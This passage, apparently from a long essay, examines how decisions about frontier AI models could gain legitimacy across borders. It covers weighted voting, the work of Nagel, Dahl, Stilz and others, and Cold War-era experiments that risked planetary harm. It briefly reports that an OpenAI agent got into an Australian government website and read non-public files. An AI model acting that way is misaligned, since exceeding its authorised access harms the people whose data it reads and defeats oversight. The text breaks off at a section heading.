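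The objection is convincing about Albert but weaker for AI. American voters, unlike British voters, elect the government that could switch off Fable 5 in every country. An international body that gave Americans a little less weight for that reason would correct a real inequality in control over people's lives. The quantum has a worse defect for fast decisions, because people have to spread it over decisions they can foresee. Someone who had used up theirs by the end of July would have had none left for Astra.

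Angell and Huseby also reject the version of proportionality that gives extra weight to the badly off. They argue that it builds one theory of justice into the voting system before anyone has voted on that theory, and that poor voters may use their extra votes to elect someone who makes them poorer. Both are reasonable objections, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that their result assumes people vote according to their interests. Angell and Huseby also object that two equally well-off people would get equal weight even if a decision would transform one life and barely affect the other. This seems mistaken. The formula above measures the change a decision makes, so the person facing the larger change would get more votes.

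They conclude that independent proportionality is the most plausible rule for someone who accepts the all-affected principle, so a sceptic like Lagerspetz can still reject both the principle and all the weights.

### An example with three populations

Suppose a decision affects 8.2 billion people: 0.35 billion in the United States, 1.4 billion in China and 6.45 billion everywhere else. Suppose also that the stakes per person are 3 for Americans, because their companies build the models, 2 for Chinese people and 1 for everyone else. These stakes are invented to show how much unequal stakes change each group's say. The row for states uses the UN's 193 members.

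| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Stakes per head of 3, 2 and 1 | 10% | 27% | 63% |

The last row comes from multiplying each population by its stake, which gives 1.05, 2.8 and 6.45, and dividing by the total of 10.3. Tripling the American stake raises the American share only from 4% to 10%. If everyone outside the United States has a stake of 1, Americans need more than about 22 times as much at stake per head (7.85 / 0.35) to hold a majority.

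*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes how to divide votes in such a project. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people do. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founding states would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models on their own, half of it split equally among them and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries that invest would get votes. Under the proportional rule, a 52% share would be right only if each American had about 24 times as much at stake as each person elsewhere.

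Forethought does not claim that they do. It defends the figure as necessary to get the United States to join, and concedes that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. This argument relies on bargaining strength, which can be lowest where the stakes are highest. Christiano, in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), explains that the party with the least to fall back on if talks fail has the most at stake in an agreement. A country with no frontier company and poorly defended hospitals is in that position when it negotiates with the United States. By his principle it should have more say than its population alone would give it, but it will probably get less because it can't easily walk away.

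### A risk of death that everyone shares

The rules look easiest to apply to extinction. If everyone might die, everyone seems to have the same stake, so proportional voting becomes one person, one vote. The equal quantum fails even here. Someone affected equally by ten decisions can use a tenth of their quantum on this one, while someone affected equally by only two can use half, which gives the second person five times as much say over the same danger.

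Even under the proportional rule, people's measured stakes in survival are unequal. A 20-year-old who dies loses more years than an 80-year-old. If one person's wellbeing is 100, another's is 25 and death is 0, the first has four times as much to lose. Taking f as the square root, to give priority to the badly off, reduces the ratio to two to one. No function that rises with wellbeing can reduce it to one, so the better-off person always gets more votes when both face death. The better reason for equal votes is the moral claim that each person's life matters equally. Angell and Huseby can give this reason, because they suggest that the value of autonomy may itself rest on equal moral worth.

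It is harder to decide what counts as a person's stake when a risk comes with a benefit. Suppose the rest of anyone's life is worth 100 points, and a training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, an expected loss of 1 point each. Americans would also gain 3 points each from the model, and others would gain nothing. On average, each American is then 2 points better off and each foreigner 1 point worse off. If votes are weighted by these net stakes, Americans hold 8% of the weighted votes and lose. To win, each would need to gain about 23 points, nearly a quarter of the value of the rest of a life. If the risk were one in a thousand, a gain of a little over 2 points would be enough.

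However, averaging can leave people with no say over a run that might kill them. If the Americans gained exactly 1 each, their benefit would cancel their risk and their stake would be zero. Christiano instead defines a person's stake as the range of plausible outcomes for their interests. Since everyone might die, everyone's stake is then close to 100, with Americans at 103, and the American share is 4%. Extinction risk makes the stakes nearly equal in this example, even though the benefits differ.

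The outcome now depends mostly on what counts as "plausible." People can imagine a way for almost any decision about a frontier model to lead to catastrophe. If every such scenario counts, all decisions about AI go to an equal vote of humanity and the proportional rule never applies. If only likely disasters count, somebody has to set the threshold, and a government that wants to go ahead will set it high.

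### Lopsided gains and a doomed small country

When a plan mostly benefits one country, whether it wins depends on how people measure the benefit. Suppose a plan to keep a powerful model inside the United States would add $8,000 a year to each American's income and cut everyone else's by $200. In dollars, Americans have 64% of the stakes and the plan wins. Now suppose average income is $80,000 in the United States and $10,000 elsewhere, and take the logarithm of income as f. This measures percentage changes, so a $200 loss counts for more on a low income. The American share falls to 17% and the plan loses. These figures are invented, but in a real dispute of this form, whoever chose the scale would also decide the outcome.

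Angell and Huseby answer the worry that proportional voting favours the rich by saying that money is only one kind of interest, that many people with modest stakes can outvote a few with large ones, and that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it. The last reply resembles the priority for the badly off that they criticise in Brighouse and Fleurbaey. They could answer that priority in autonomy is not a theory of who should have how much money. Someone would still have to judge who has little autonomy.

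Proportional voting gives a small group facing a terrible loss more say than the other rules do, but it may not give enough. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would let an enemy kill everyone in a country of one million, each with about 40 years left to live, and would give everyone else a benefit worth two days of life. The country gets about 0.01% of the votes under one person, one vote, and one vote in 193 under one state, one vote. Proportional voting raises its share to 47%, which is still too little to win, because its people would lose 14.6 billion days of life in total and the other 8.2 billion people would gain 16.4 billion.

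Angell and Huseby would not accept this, because they think equal moral worth forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive human rights from proportionality, arguing that only the individual has a stake in their own body and thoughts. That argument doesn't cover this case, because the other 8.2 billion people do have a stake, though a trivial one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave the question of when to overrule a vote to a full theory of justice. On either view, the small country's protection has to come from something other than how votes are weighted.

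### Who measures the stakes

Lagerspetz thinks weighted voting assumes agreement on most of what political opponents fight over. Before anyone can assign weights, people must agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how much it affects them and how to balance those interests fairly. He is also suspicious of weighted voting because of its history. Local elections in Sweden and Finland once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes depending on the tax they paid, and Prussia's three-class system let the richest 13–20% of men dominate its politics. Both systems were justified partly by the argument that people with more property had more at stake.

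A frontier AI company or its government could make the same argument today. It has invested the most, will lose the most if a model is withheld, and holds most of the data on the model's dangers. The modern equivalent of the Swedish tax register might be OpenAI's own forecast of who Astra would hurt.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey want people with larger stakes to get more power, and they accept rough categories where exact measurement is not feasible. A body judging a release could, for instance, give a weight of 100 to people whose lives are in danger, 10 to people who might lose their livelihoods and 1 to people who would merely be inconvenienced. The numbers would be crude, but outsiders could at least contest them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also refuse extra votes to experts, who could influence a decision only by persuading others. An engineer who understands Astra better than a hospital patient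 does would get no extra weight for that knowledge.

When a decision risks human extinction, future people may have more at stake than everyone now alive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give future people's share of the vote to trustees, and they think the whole electorate should fill that role. Spreading the extra share evenly over all voters leaves each country's percentage of the vote unchanged, which avoids a contest over who represents future people. But it does nothing for future people if living voters care only about themselves.

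*Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca, 2025) suggests a way to apply the principle without weighting votes. Each voter first makes a claim on their own behalf, then weighs everyone's claims as a judge, by how much is at stake for each person, and then casts an ordinary vote. This suits fast decisions, because a council of a dozen ministers could do it in an afternoon. But it depends on ministers weighing strangers' losses honestly, which voters at home give them little reason to do.

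In *Should all votes have equal weight?*, Lebrun gives a more philosophical defence of weighted voting. He accepts that many objections to it are valid, but argues that they express a trade-off between values that people already made when they chose to decide by vote, so consistency requires them to weight the votes too. His argument would not persuade anyone who, like Lagerspetz, values voting because it treats citizens as equals.

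### Floors and vetoes

A floor guarantees a group a minimum share of the votes, whatever its population or stakes. Forethought includes one, which divides 5% of the votes equally among qualifying countries. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% of the votes. For a country of one million people, this is more than double its share of the world's population, but far too little to block a decision.

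Even a much larger floor can leave a voter with no influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a voter with one vote who faces three voters with two votes each. A majority needs four of the seven votes. Any two of the larger voters have four, and one of them plus the small voter has only three, so the small voter can never change the result. Abizadeh argues in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* that permanent minorities, such as French speakers in Canada, have less real power even when their votes have the same formal weight as everyone else's, because fewer people vote with them.

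A veto gives real power to a group of any size. One version would require two majorities:

a proposal passes if more than half of the weighted votes favour it, and more than half of the votes in each protected group favour it

The country of one million could then block the release that would kill its people. Forethought proposes a similar rule for major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding states, so any four founders could block one.

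Whether that check works depends on the details. The draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions the two-thirds of votes but not the founders' agreement. If companies, which have no votes, bought the whole 23% open to later investors, and only shares that carry votes were counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. That is just over two-thirds, so it could make every major decision alone. But the proposal also gives the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centres, so a founder could enforce a veto even if Washington ignored the vote.

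Vetoes cause problems when a risk threatens everybody, because every country would then be a protected group and any one of them could stop a training run. A country that expected the model to cure its sick could also claim a veto over a pause. If both vetoes succeeded, the countries would agree on nothing, and the company would carry on with whatever it was already doing. A voting rule for AI therefore has to state what happens when no option passes, since in most cases today the developer then decides.

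One way to limit the damage from vetoes is to allow them only against steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, and to decide reversible steps by weighted majority. A small country could then stop a release that endangered its people, but it could not force a release on everyone else by vetoing a delay. The distinction is imperfect because a pause can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whom the delayed AI might have helped save. But a pause can end as soon as the evidence changes, and a group that loses a vote on a pause can ask for another vote the following week.

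## Asking whether legitimacy can exist beyond the state

A voting rule for AI needs a body with the right to apply it, and many politicians and philosophers doubt that any body above the state could have that right. The US government expressed this doubt on 23 September 2026 at a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI, which France had called. The meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

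His reason was that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and he told other governments to do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted each state to set its own controls, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their lead (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

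Kratsios had told the Council much the same a year earlier (the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). But his government does want other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models, which is the aim of an executive order on AI exports described in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios said that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, and that full self-sufficiency is unrealistic (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). A British hospital that took this advice would have lost its model in June, on the order of an official whom British voters cannot remove.

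### Nagel on sovereignty and justification

A bad record on consistency does not refute Kratsios's principle. The philosopher Thomas Nagel carefully defended a similar principle in *The Problem of Global Justice* (Nagel, 2005; republished in Spanish, Nagel, 2015). He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who thought justice impossible without a sovereign. On this view, fair rules work only if large numbers of people follow them, and nobody can count on others to do so unless a central authority can make and enforce the law. Nagel thinks this applies even to generous people, who also need to know that their restraint is part of a system that works.

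He then asks why fellow citizens owe each other more than humanitarian help. His answer is that a state forces its laws on its citizens and also acts in their name, expecting them to accept its decisions even when they would have chosen differently. Since it demands their active cooperation, they can demand a justification, and a state that offered none would be relying on pure coercion. The size of the effect on people's lives can't fully explain what citizens owe each other, because being born in a poor country shapes a life as much as being born to poor parents.

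Immigration law shows the limits of a state's duty to justify its decisions. It can completely change a foreigner's life, but the state enforces it against foreigners without acting in their name or expecting them to accept it. On Nagel's view, the state therefore doesn't have to explain why it gave their interests less weight. It only has to respect their basic human rights.

The June order looks much like an immigration law. Lutnick owed Americans a justification, but on this reasoning he owed a British patient only respect for basic rights. Nagel was writing about social and economic justice, so someone could accept his conclusion and still want foreigners to have a say over dangerous models. They would need a different argument, because Nagel ties the demand for justification to being ruled, and OpenAI does not rule the people Astra endangers.

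Nagel extends his argument to autocracies, where people have little say in their laws. He holds that even a colonial power expects its subjects to uphold the law as participants, so in a thin sense it rules in their name. The subjects of dictators therefore still have claims, but the boundary he draws becomes less sharp. Cohen and Sabel (2006) argue that there is a large middle ground between humanitarian aid and the full equality that citizens owe each other. A poor country can't realistically leave the World Trade Organization, so the organisation's rules bind its people in practice. They can at least demand that the rule-makers hear them and take their interests into account.

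Nagel's Hobbesian starting point is less convincing when no state can protect its people. Hobbes was not much troubled by the lack of a world government. He described kings as facing each other like gladiators, with guns on their frontiers, but thought their subjects could still work in safety behind those frontiers. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia has a working state, and it still did not prevent the intrusion. If states can no longer keep their people safe on their own, Hobbes's reasoning supports a common authority over whatever threatens them all.

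Nagel could accept that as a reason of self-interest and still deny that the governments owe each other justice before such an authority exists. He thinks that power has historically come before legitimacy, so global justice will probably begin with effective institutions that are illegitimate at first. This is a claim about how institutions have developed, and it does not permit a coalition to found one by force and justify it later. It is also little help when a decision must be made within four weeks. Nobody can build a sovereign in that time, which makes Nagel's pessimism about global justice more convincing. But the short deadline does not weaken the duty not to harm outsiders, which exists before any institution does.

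### Dahl and Miller on size and trust

Robert Dahl, who did much to advance the all-affected principle, was sceptical about international democracy. His 1999 essay *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* takes democracy to mean, at a minimum, that the people control what their government does. The larger the political unit, the less influence each citizen has and the more they must leave to representatives. Even in established democracies, ordinary citizens have little control over foreign policy, which small elites mostly decide. Dahl concludes that citizens would have still less control over an international organisation, which would need its own parties, elections and public debate to be as democratic as a national democracy. He thinks people should see such organisations as systems of bargaining among bureaucrats and politicians. They may be worth having, but he thinks the loss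 of democracy is a drawback that nobody should hide by calling them democratic.

The scale of a world parliament would be daunting. If it had 720 seats, like the European Parliament, each member would represent about 11 million people, compared with a little over 100,000 for a British MP.

Dahl had also described the choice as a dilemma, in a 1994 article. Citizens can keep a small political unit that they influence but that can't handle the most important problems, or join a larger one that can handle those problems but gives them little influence. The small unit is much less attractive when no state can shield its people from a decision. An international body in which Britain had a weak voice might still give British citizens more control over AI than a Parliament that could not stop the release of Astra.

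Speed strengthens Dahl's argument about international bodies but undermines his contrast with states. Nobody could hold a worldwide election campaign about Astra in 27 days. But Americans had no vote or public debate on the June order either, and their elected representatives were asking about the procedure after the order had taken effect. When a decision is made in one evening, the realistic comparison is between officials from one government and officials from several, and the public takes no part in either case.

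The British philosopher David Miller argues in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that democracy, if it means people reasoning together about what to do, requires enough mutual trust and common ground. Citizens need to believe that their opponents argue sincerely and will respect the result after losing. They also need some shared principles, so that each side can offer reasons the other recognises. And the group has to last, because people make concessions more readily when they expect to benefit from others' concessions later. Miller thinks nations sometimes meet these conditions, but that humanity as a whole does not.

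The Security Council meeting gives Miller's view some support. Its members heard the same warnings and disagreed about whether the danger called for any joint authority. Ryan Nabil makes a related practical argument in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Nabil), that UN members are too divided, and the policy problems of AI too varied, for one global agency to manage. But people who share little can still agree that they don't want to lose their hospitals to a cyberattack. Miller's conditions matter most for a government that must tax, spend and settle moral disputes year after year. A body with one narrow job, such as checking whether a model can break into power grids, needs much less trust, especially if its members can repeat the test themselves.

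Trust takes decades to build, so Miller's objection to a world vote is much stronger when there is little time to decide. This does not weaken the case for agreeing on tests and inspectors beforehand, because then nobody has to build trust during the emergency.

### Stilz on self-determination

Many defenders of a worldwide demos rely on the idea that people should govern their own lives. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, the political philosopher Stilz argues that this idea counts against their view. She begins with individuals, who may choose whom to marry and what work to do, although their choices affect others. Organisations have similar rights. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, and if they had all been entitled to vote on admissions, they would have outnumbered its students and staff and could have admitted themselves. Political communities have such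 rights too, so the Navajo Nation may decide which language its schools teach in, even if textbook sellers and English teachers lose out. For Stilz, then, who gets to decide depends on a prior account of rights and the limits that justice sets to them.

She doubts that a vote among billions would give anyone control over their own life. If a large group of friends votes on what one of them will eat for dinner, that person is less free than if they had chosen for themselves. Each person's share of a global vote would be tiny, and the losers would live under decisions they rejected.

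On her own account of self-determination, people govern themselves when they value a common enterprise and endorse the way it makes decisions. For example, she would rather have her university department choose new colleagues by its own procedure, even when it picks someone she opposed, than have the dean impose her favourite. To show that votes can't replace this shared commitment, she imagines the United States annexing its zone of occupied Germany in 1945 after a joint referendum in which Americans outnumbered Germans. The annexation would be illegitimate even though everybody's vote counted equally.

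She also argues that a joint vote may not give outsiders the best results. Suppose that pollution from Peru's factories blows into Bolivia, and the two countries vote together on limiting it. If nearly all of the 30 million Peruvians put their jobs first, the 10 million Bolivians lose. They might do better with a commission that hears their case and allows appeals but gives them no vote. Britain would have been in Bolivia's position in a joint vote with the United States on foreign access to Fable, because Americans outnumber the British by about five to one.

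This is a strong case against a world referendum but a much weaker one against international authority over AI, because Stilz severely limits self-determination. A people may not make decisions that significantly harm outsiders or threaten their essential rights, and decisions with such effects across borders must be regulated. She suggests international courts or oversight bodies, perhaps with guaranteed seats for non-Western states. Other states may also require a people to join global institutions when basic justice depends on its cooperation, as she thinks it does for climate change and refugees. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI danger that no country can keep out. Kratsios could cite Stilz against a global parliament, but not against a regulator that protects foreigners from serious harm.

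Releasing a model that helps criminals attack foreign hospitals would plausibly fall outside the rights Stilz defends. Banning foreign access is harder to classify, because outsiders lose a benefit, and she allows a people to disappoint outsiders unless doing so breaches a duty of justice. She also does not claim to have refuted every argument for global democracy. Some philosophers defend democracy because equal votes publicly recognise people as equals, and she leaves open whether that argument applies beyond the state.

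International courts can act within a short window, but they can't always enforce their orders. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to halt the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, in Arizona. Within a day, the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution, but Arizona executed him anyway. The court could hear the case only because the United States had accepted its jurisdiction under a treaty protocol, which the United States left in 2005.

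### Whether a demos has to come first

Laura Valentini challenged the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy" in a 2014 article. She distinguished four possible meanings of "demos" and argued that none of them gives a reason to abandon global democracy as an ideal. In her view, a lack of trust or shared public debate is a reason to start creating them. Stilz grants that gradual steps might one day make a just global democracy feasible, but she thinks that global democracy today would produce worse decisions than courts and regulators would.

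Jürgen Habermas made a similar argument in the 1990s, when opponents of a European constitution said there was no European people to adopt it. He replied that shared institutions help create the civic bond they depend on, as they had in the nation states. Stilz's account of how a people forms is surprisingly close to his. She argues that peoples do not exist before politics but form when individuals cooperate through institutions and come to value doing so. She adds that this sometimes fails and leaves a minority permanently alienated.

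Arash Abizadeh goes further and argues that the demos is in principle unbounded, because borders are an exercise of power over the people they keep out. On his view, the self-government of separate peoples derives from the self-government of a global demos. Stilz answers that if a global majority abolished the Navajo Nation's self-government, the Navajo would have no reason to regard the decision as binding. That seems right, but the example shows only that a global demos would need to respect limits, which Abizadeh can accept.

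Valentini and Habermas have good replies to Dahl and Miller when there are decades to act, but neither reply helps a minister who has four weeks. If legitimacy beyond the state is possible that quickly, it has to come from a standard that an institution can meet without a world electorate.

### Standards that do not need a world electorate

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for legitimacy beyond the state in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They say a legitimate institution has the right to rule, meaning that it is justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that people have reasons to go along with it even when a particular rule doesn't suit them. They argue that the consent of states isn't enough, since weak states often have little choice and autocrats don't speak for their people.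 Global democracy would be enough, but it isn't feasible, so they combine several tests. A coalition formed in a hurry could meet these tests only in part.

| Buchanan and Keohane's test | What it requires | A new AI coalition after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Democratic states continue to agree to it | Possible if governments can join without waiting for their parliaments |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not commit serious injustices | Possible |
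| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do much better | Easier to show when the alternative is one company deciding alone |
| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated aims and procedures | No record to judge yet |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information, criticise it and press it to change its terms | Possible for published reasons, harder for secret test results |

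June's decision failed the last test most clearly, and secrecy about dangerous flaws makes that test the hardest to meet. Buchanan and Keohane rely on outside groups to check and publicise what an institution does, and don't expect ordinary people to examine the evidence themselves. A coalition could therefore let an independent institute test the model and announce its conclusion without publishing the flaw. Critics can reasonably say that the standard is too weak, since an institution could meet it even if hardly anyone affected had voted for it. But unlike an election-based standard, it gives a new body a way to earn legitimacy as its record grows.

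Thomas Christiano instead proposes a fair association of democratic states, which make agreements on behalf of their citizens. He rejects a world parliament because people in different countries have very unequal stakes in its decisions, and because there are no global parties, media and interest groups to connect citizens to it. A state's consent counts only if states represent their people and the bargaining is fair, so a powerful state can't just offer a poor one a choice between bad terms and exclusion. For some aims, such as preventing environmental catastrophe, cooperation is a moral duty, and a state that refuses to join needs a defensible reason.

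This would require Kratsios to show why national rules are enough to contain the danger, rather than dismiss the alternative as a "globalist scheme". The need for speed would not excuse him, because a government can explain its reasons in an afternoon. Christiano's proposed association of democracies could speak for only a minority of those at risk, since 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024, according to the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems. It would also leave out China, which builds its own frontier models. Admitting autocracies would make the agreement more effective, but the consent behind it would mean less.

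*Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), by Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik, argues that international bodies can strengthen democracy at home by restraining special interests, protecting minorities and improving the quality of public debate. Trade rules, for example, make it harder for one protected industry to raise prices for everybody else. In June, an international testing body could have reported whether the jailbreak was as dangerous as the government believed. American voters would have benefited along with everyone else, because Congress had no independent account of the jailbreak either.

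Their argument is the best answer to the claim that global governance must deprive Americans of self-government. It assumes that international bodies are harder to capture than national ones. Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi disputed this in a 2011 reply, pointing out that organised interests also lobby international organisations. Their concern has some force for AI, because a testing body would depend for access, and often for expertise, on the few companies that build the models.

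### Starting from the institutions that already exist

The political theorist Terry Macdonald thinks that philosophers have spent too long designing a political community for the world. Many separate bodies, including states, companies, charities, networks and markets, already have power over people's lives, and she would make each of them more inclusive of the people it affects. She also defines political participation broadly. People help to shape institutions when they comply, stall, protest, or give or withdraw money, and these actions can express political judgements without a vote.

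For frontier AI, Macdonald's approach would have reformers start with OpenAI's release process, the institutes that test models, the cloud companies that run them and the hospitals that buy them. Each could include affected people without waiting for a treaty. Her critics worry that starting from existing institutions means accepting whatever injustices produced them. She answers that someone can condemn those injustices and still find something worth building on. The harder problem with Astra is that quiet forms of influence, such as cancelling a subscription, need time and an alternative. A person whose electricity supplier is vulnerable to attack has nothing to withdraw from. Macdonald's approach would work for that person only if the process included them before September.

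*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, by the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, applies the debate to AI. They complain that discussions of AI governance mostly focus on avoiding bad outcomes and neglect the decision-making process. They assume that AI governance has to be global and that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short. Someone convinced by Buchanan and Keohane would ask why the minimum has to be democratic when worldwide democracy isn't feasible. Erman and Furendal could reply that lowering the standard to whatever is currently possible would make almost any powerful body legitimate.

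They also distinguish the governance of AI from governance by AI, in which systems make some of the decisions, and argue that handing over certain kinds of decision would damage legitimacy. Having little time to decide makes this tempting. A government with minutes to respond to a spreading attack may want software to cut off access automatically. The people who set the software's thresholds in advance would then be making the real decision, while they could still consult others.

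Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, offers a way to connect AI with Nagel's view. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he draws on Rawls to argue that AI increasingly shapes the basic institutions of society, and that when it does, people can demand a public justification for how it works. His argument concerns justice within a society. But if a British hospital or benefits office comes to depend on an American model, British citizens can demand that justification from their own government, which then has to answer for a system that the US government can switch off. Even someone who thinks justice applies only within a state should therefore want the British government to obtain some guarantee about that system.

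### What a statist still owes outsiders

Statists think that the full demands of justice or democracy apply only within a state. Almost all of them accept that outsiders have some claims, but they differ on how much outsiders can claim. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, discusses the contrast between Nagel's political approach to global justice and the cosmopolitan one, which extends equal concern to everybody. For Nagel, the duties to everybody include helping people in desperate need and respecting rights such as bodily integrity and freedom of speech and religion. A state may insist that others leave it alone only if it does not harm them. Rawls adds duties to keep treaties and to help societies too poor to sustain decent institutions. Stilz requires decision-makers to weigh outsiders' interests fairly, even when she gives those outsiders no vote.

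These duties are demanding when the technology can do damage anywhere. A government that takes the duty not to harm seriously would have to find out whether a model built on its territory endangers foreigners before the developer releases it. It would have to warn them of any dangers it found, and it could not justify their losses by its own citizens' gains. So a statist cannot rely only on Kratsios's principle that each government should look after its own people, because that principle leaves out what Americans owe to the Australians whose files an American company's agent read.

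The June order is a less clear case, because Washington took away a benefit and the statist's minimum is mostly about harm. An official could say that nobody has a right to another country's software, but a clinic that reorganised its work around a tool can be worse off after suddenly losing it than if it had never had it, so withdrawal can be a harm too. Respecting the minimum would not have required a treaty or a foreign vote. Lutnick could have given hospitals abroad a few weeks to switch, or exempted them as he later exempted American operators of critical infrastructure. If he thought the danger too great for either, he could have told their governments why.

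## Judging a risk imposed on everyone: from the Trinity test to particle colliders

A duty not to harm outsiders is easy to apply when the harm is certain, but most decisions about frontier AI only create a chance of harm, and people disagree about how large that chance is. OpenAI's release of Astra, for example, may have raised the odds that someone else would attack a hospital. Physicists faced this problem long before AI companies did. Since 1942, small groups of scientists and officials have several times asked whether a planned experiment might damage or even destroy the planet, and then gone ahead with it.

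### Trinity and "three in a million"

The first such group worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942 its physicists wondered whether a bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. Hans Bethe estimated that the first bomb would reach neither the temperature nor the pressure needed, according to Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, but nobody had yet measured the reaction rates needed to settle the matter. Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that they decided to continue and estimate the danger as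 they went.

The project's bomb test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The report that sets out the safety argument, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, is dated April 1946, nine months after the explosion. A burning patch of air can ignite the air next to it only if fusion releases energy faster than the patch loses it as radiation. The three physicists made pessimistic assumptions wherever they lacked data, and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains. But as Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted more work done because the argument was complex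 and had little experimental support.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *American Weekly* and reported that he would have stopped the project if the odds of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations had put them slightly lower. Later accounts, including Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, often change this to one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent doubts that any calculation produced either figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article, so he probably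 thought that three in a million was about as much risk as the project could accept.

If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, that risk works out as follows:

expected deaths = probability × population = 0.000003 × 8,200,000,000 = 24,600

With the 1945 population of about 2.3 billion, the answer is roughly 7,000, and with today's population and odds of one in three million, it is about 2,700. None of these numbers is a forecast, because the bomb would have killed either everybody in this way or nobody. They only let us compare the gamble with a certain loss. Few people would let a government run an experiment that was sure to kill 24,600 strangers around the world unless it prevented something much worse. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Yet he accepted a small risk of ending mankind, and the Nazis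 had already lost by the day of the test.

Nobody outside the secret project reviewed the analysis or had a chance to object. The public learned from Compton in the 1950s about the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The test also scattered radioactive fallout over families in New Mexico whom nobody had warned, a much more likely harm than a burning atmosphere.

### Bombs and copper needles in space

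In 1958 the United States set off three small nuclear bombs high above the South Atlantic, in a secret operation called Argus, to see whether the earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons they released. The *New York Times* revealed this the following March. The government announced its next big experiment, Starfish Prime, in advance. It planned to explode a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Astronomers in Britain and elsewhere objected that this might disturb the natural radiation belts around the earth, but scientists advising the White House expected any effect to be small and brief. President Kennedy allowed the test, which took place on 9 July 1962. It created an artificial radiation belt, parts of which lasted for years, and crippled several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first, which had been in orbit for less than three months.

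Kennedy's advisers studied a planetary experiment for months, with the public watching, and still got it wrong. Although their mistake destroyed satellites and killed no one, it is a good reason to distrust reassurance from scientists the experimenter chose.

Project West Ford turned out better. The US military wanted to reflect its radio signals off a ring of 480 million copper needles around the earth, each less than two centimetres long. Astronomers feared that the needles would spoil their observations, and the International Astronomical Union protested. American scientific panels reviewed the plan, and the government promised to launch no more needles until scientists had studied the first batch. The first release failed in 1961. The second, in May 1963, worked, and most of the needles fell back to earth within a few years, as their designers had calculated. Foreign astronomers knew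 enough about the plan to object, but they had no vote on it and no court in which to challenge it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 now obliges states to consult other states before an experiment that might harmfully interfere with those states' activities in space.

### Ten weeks to review a collider

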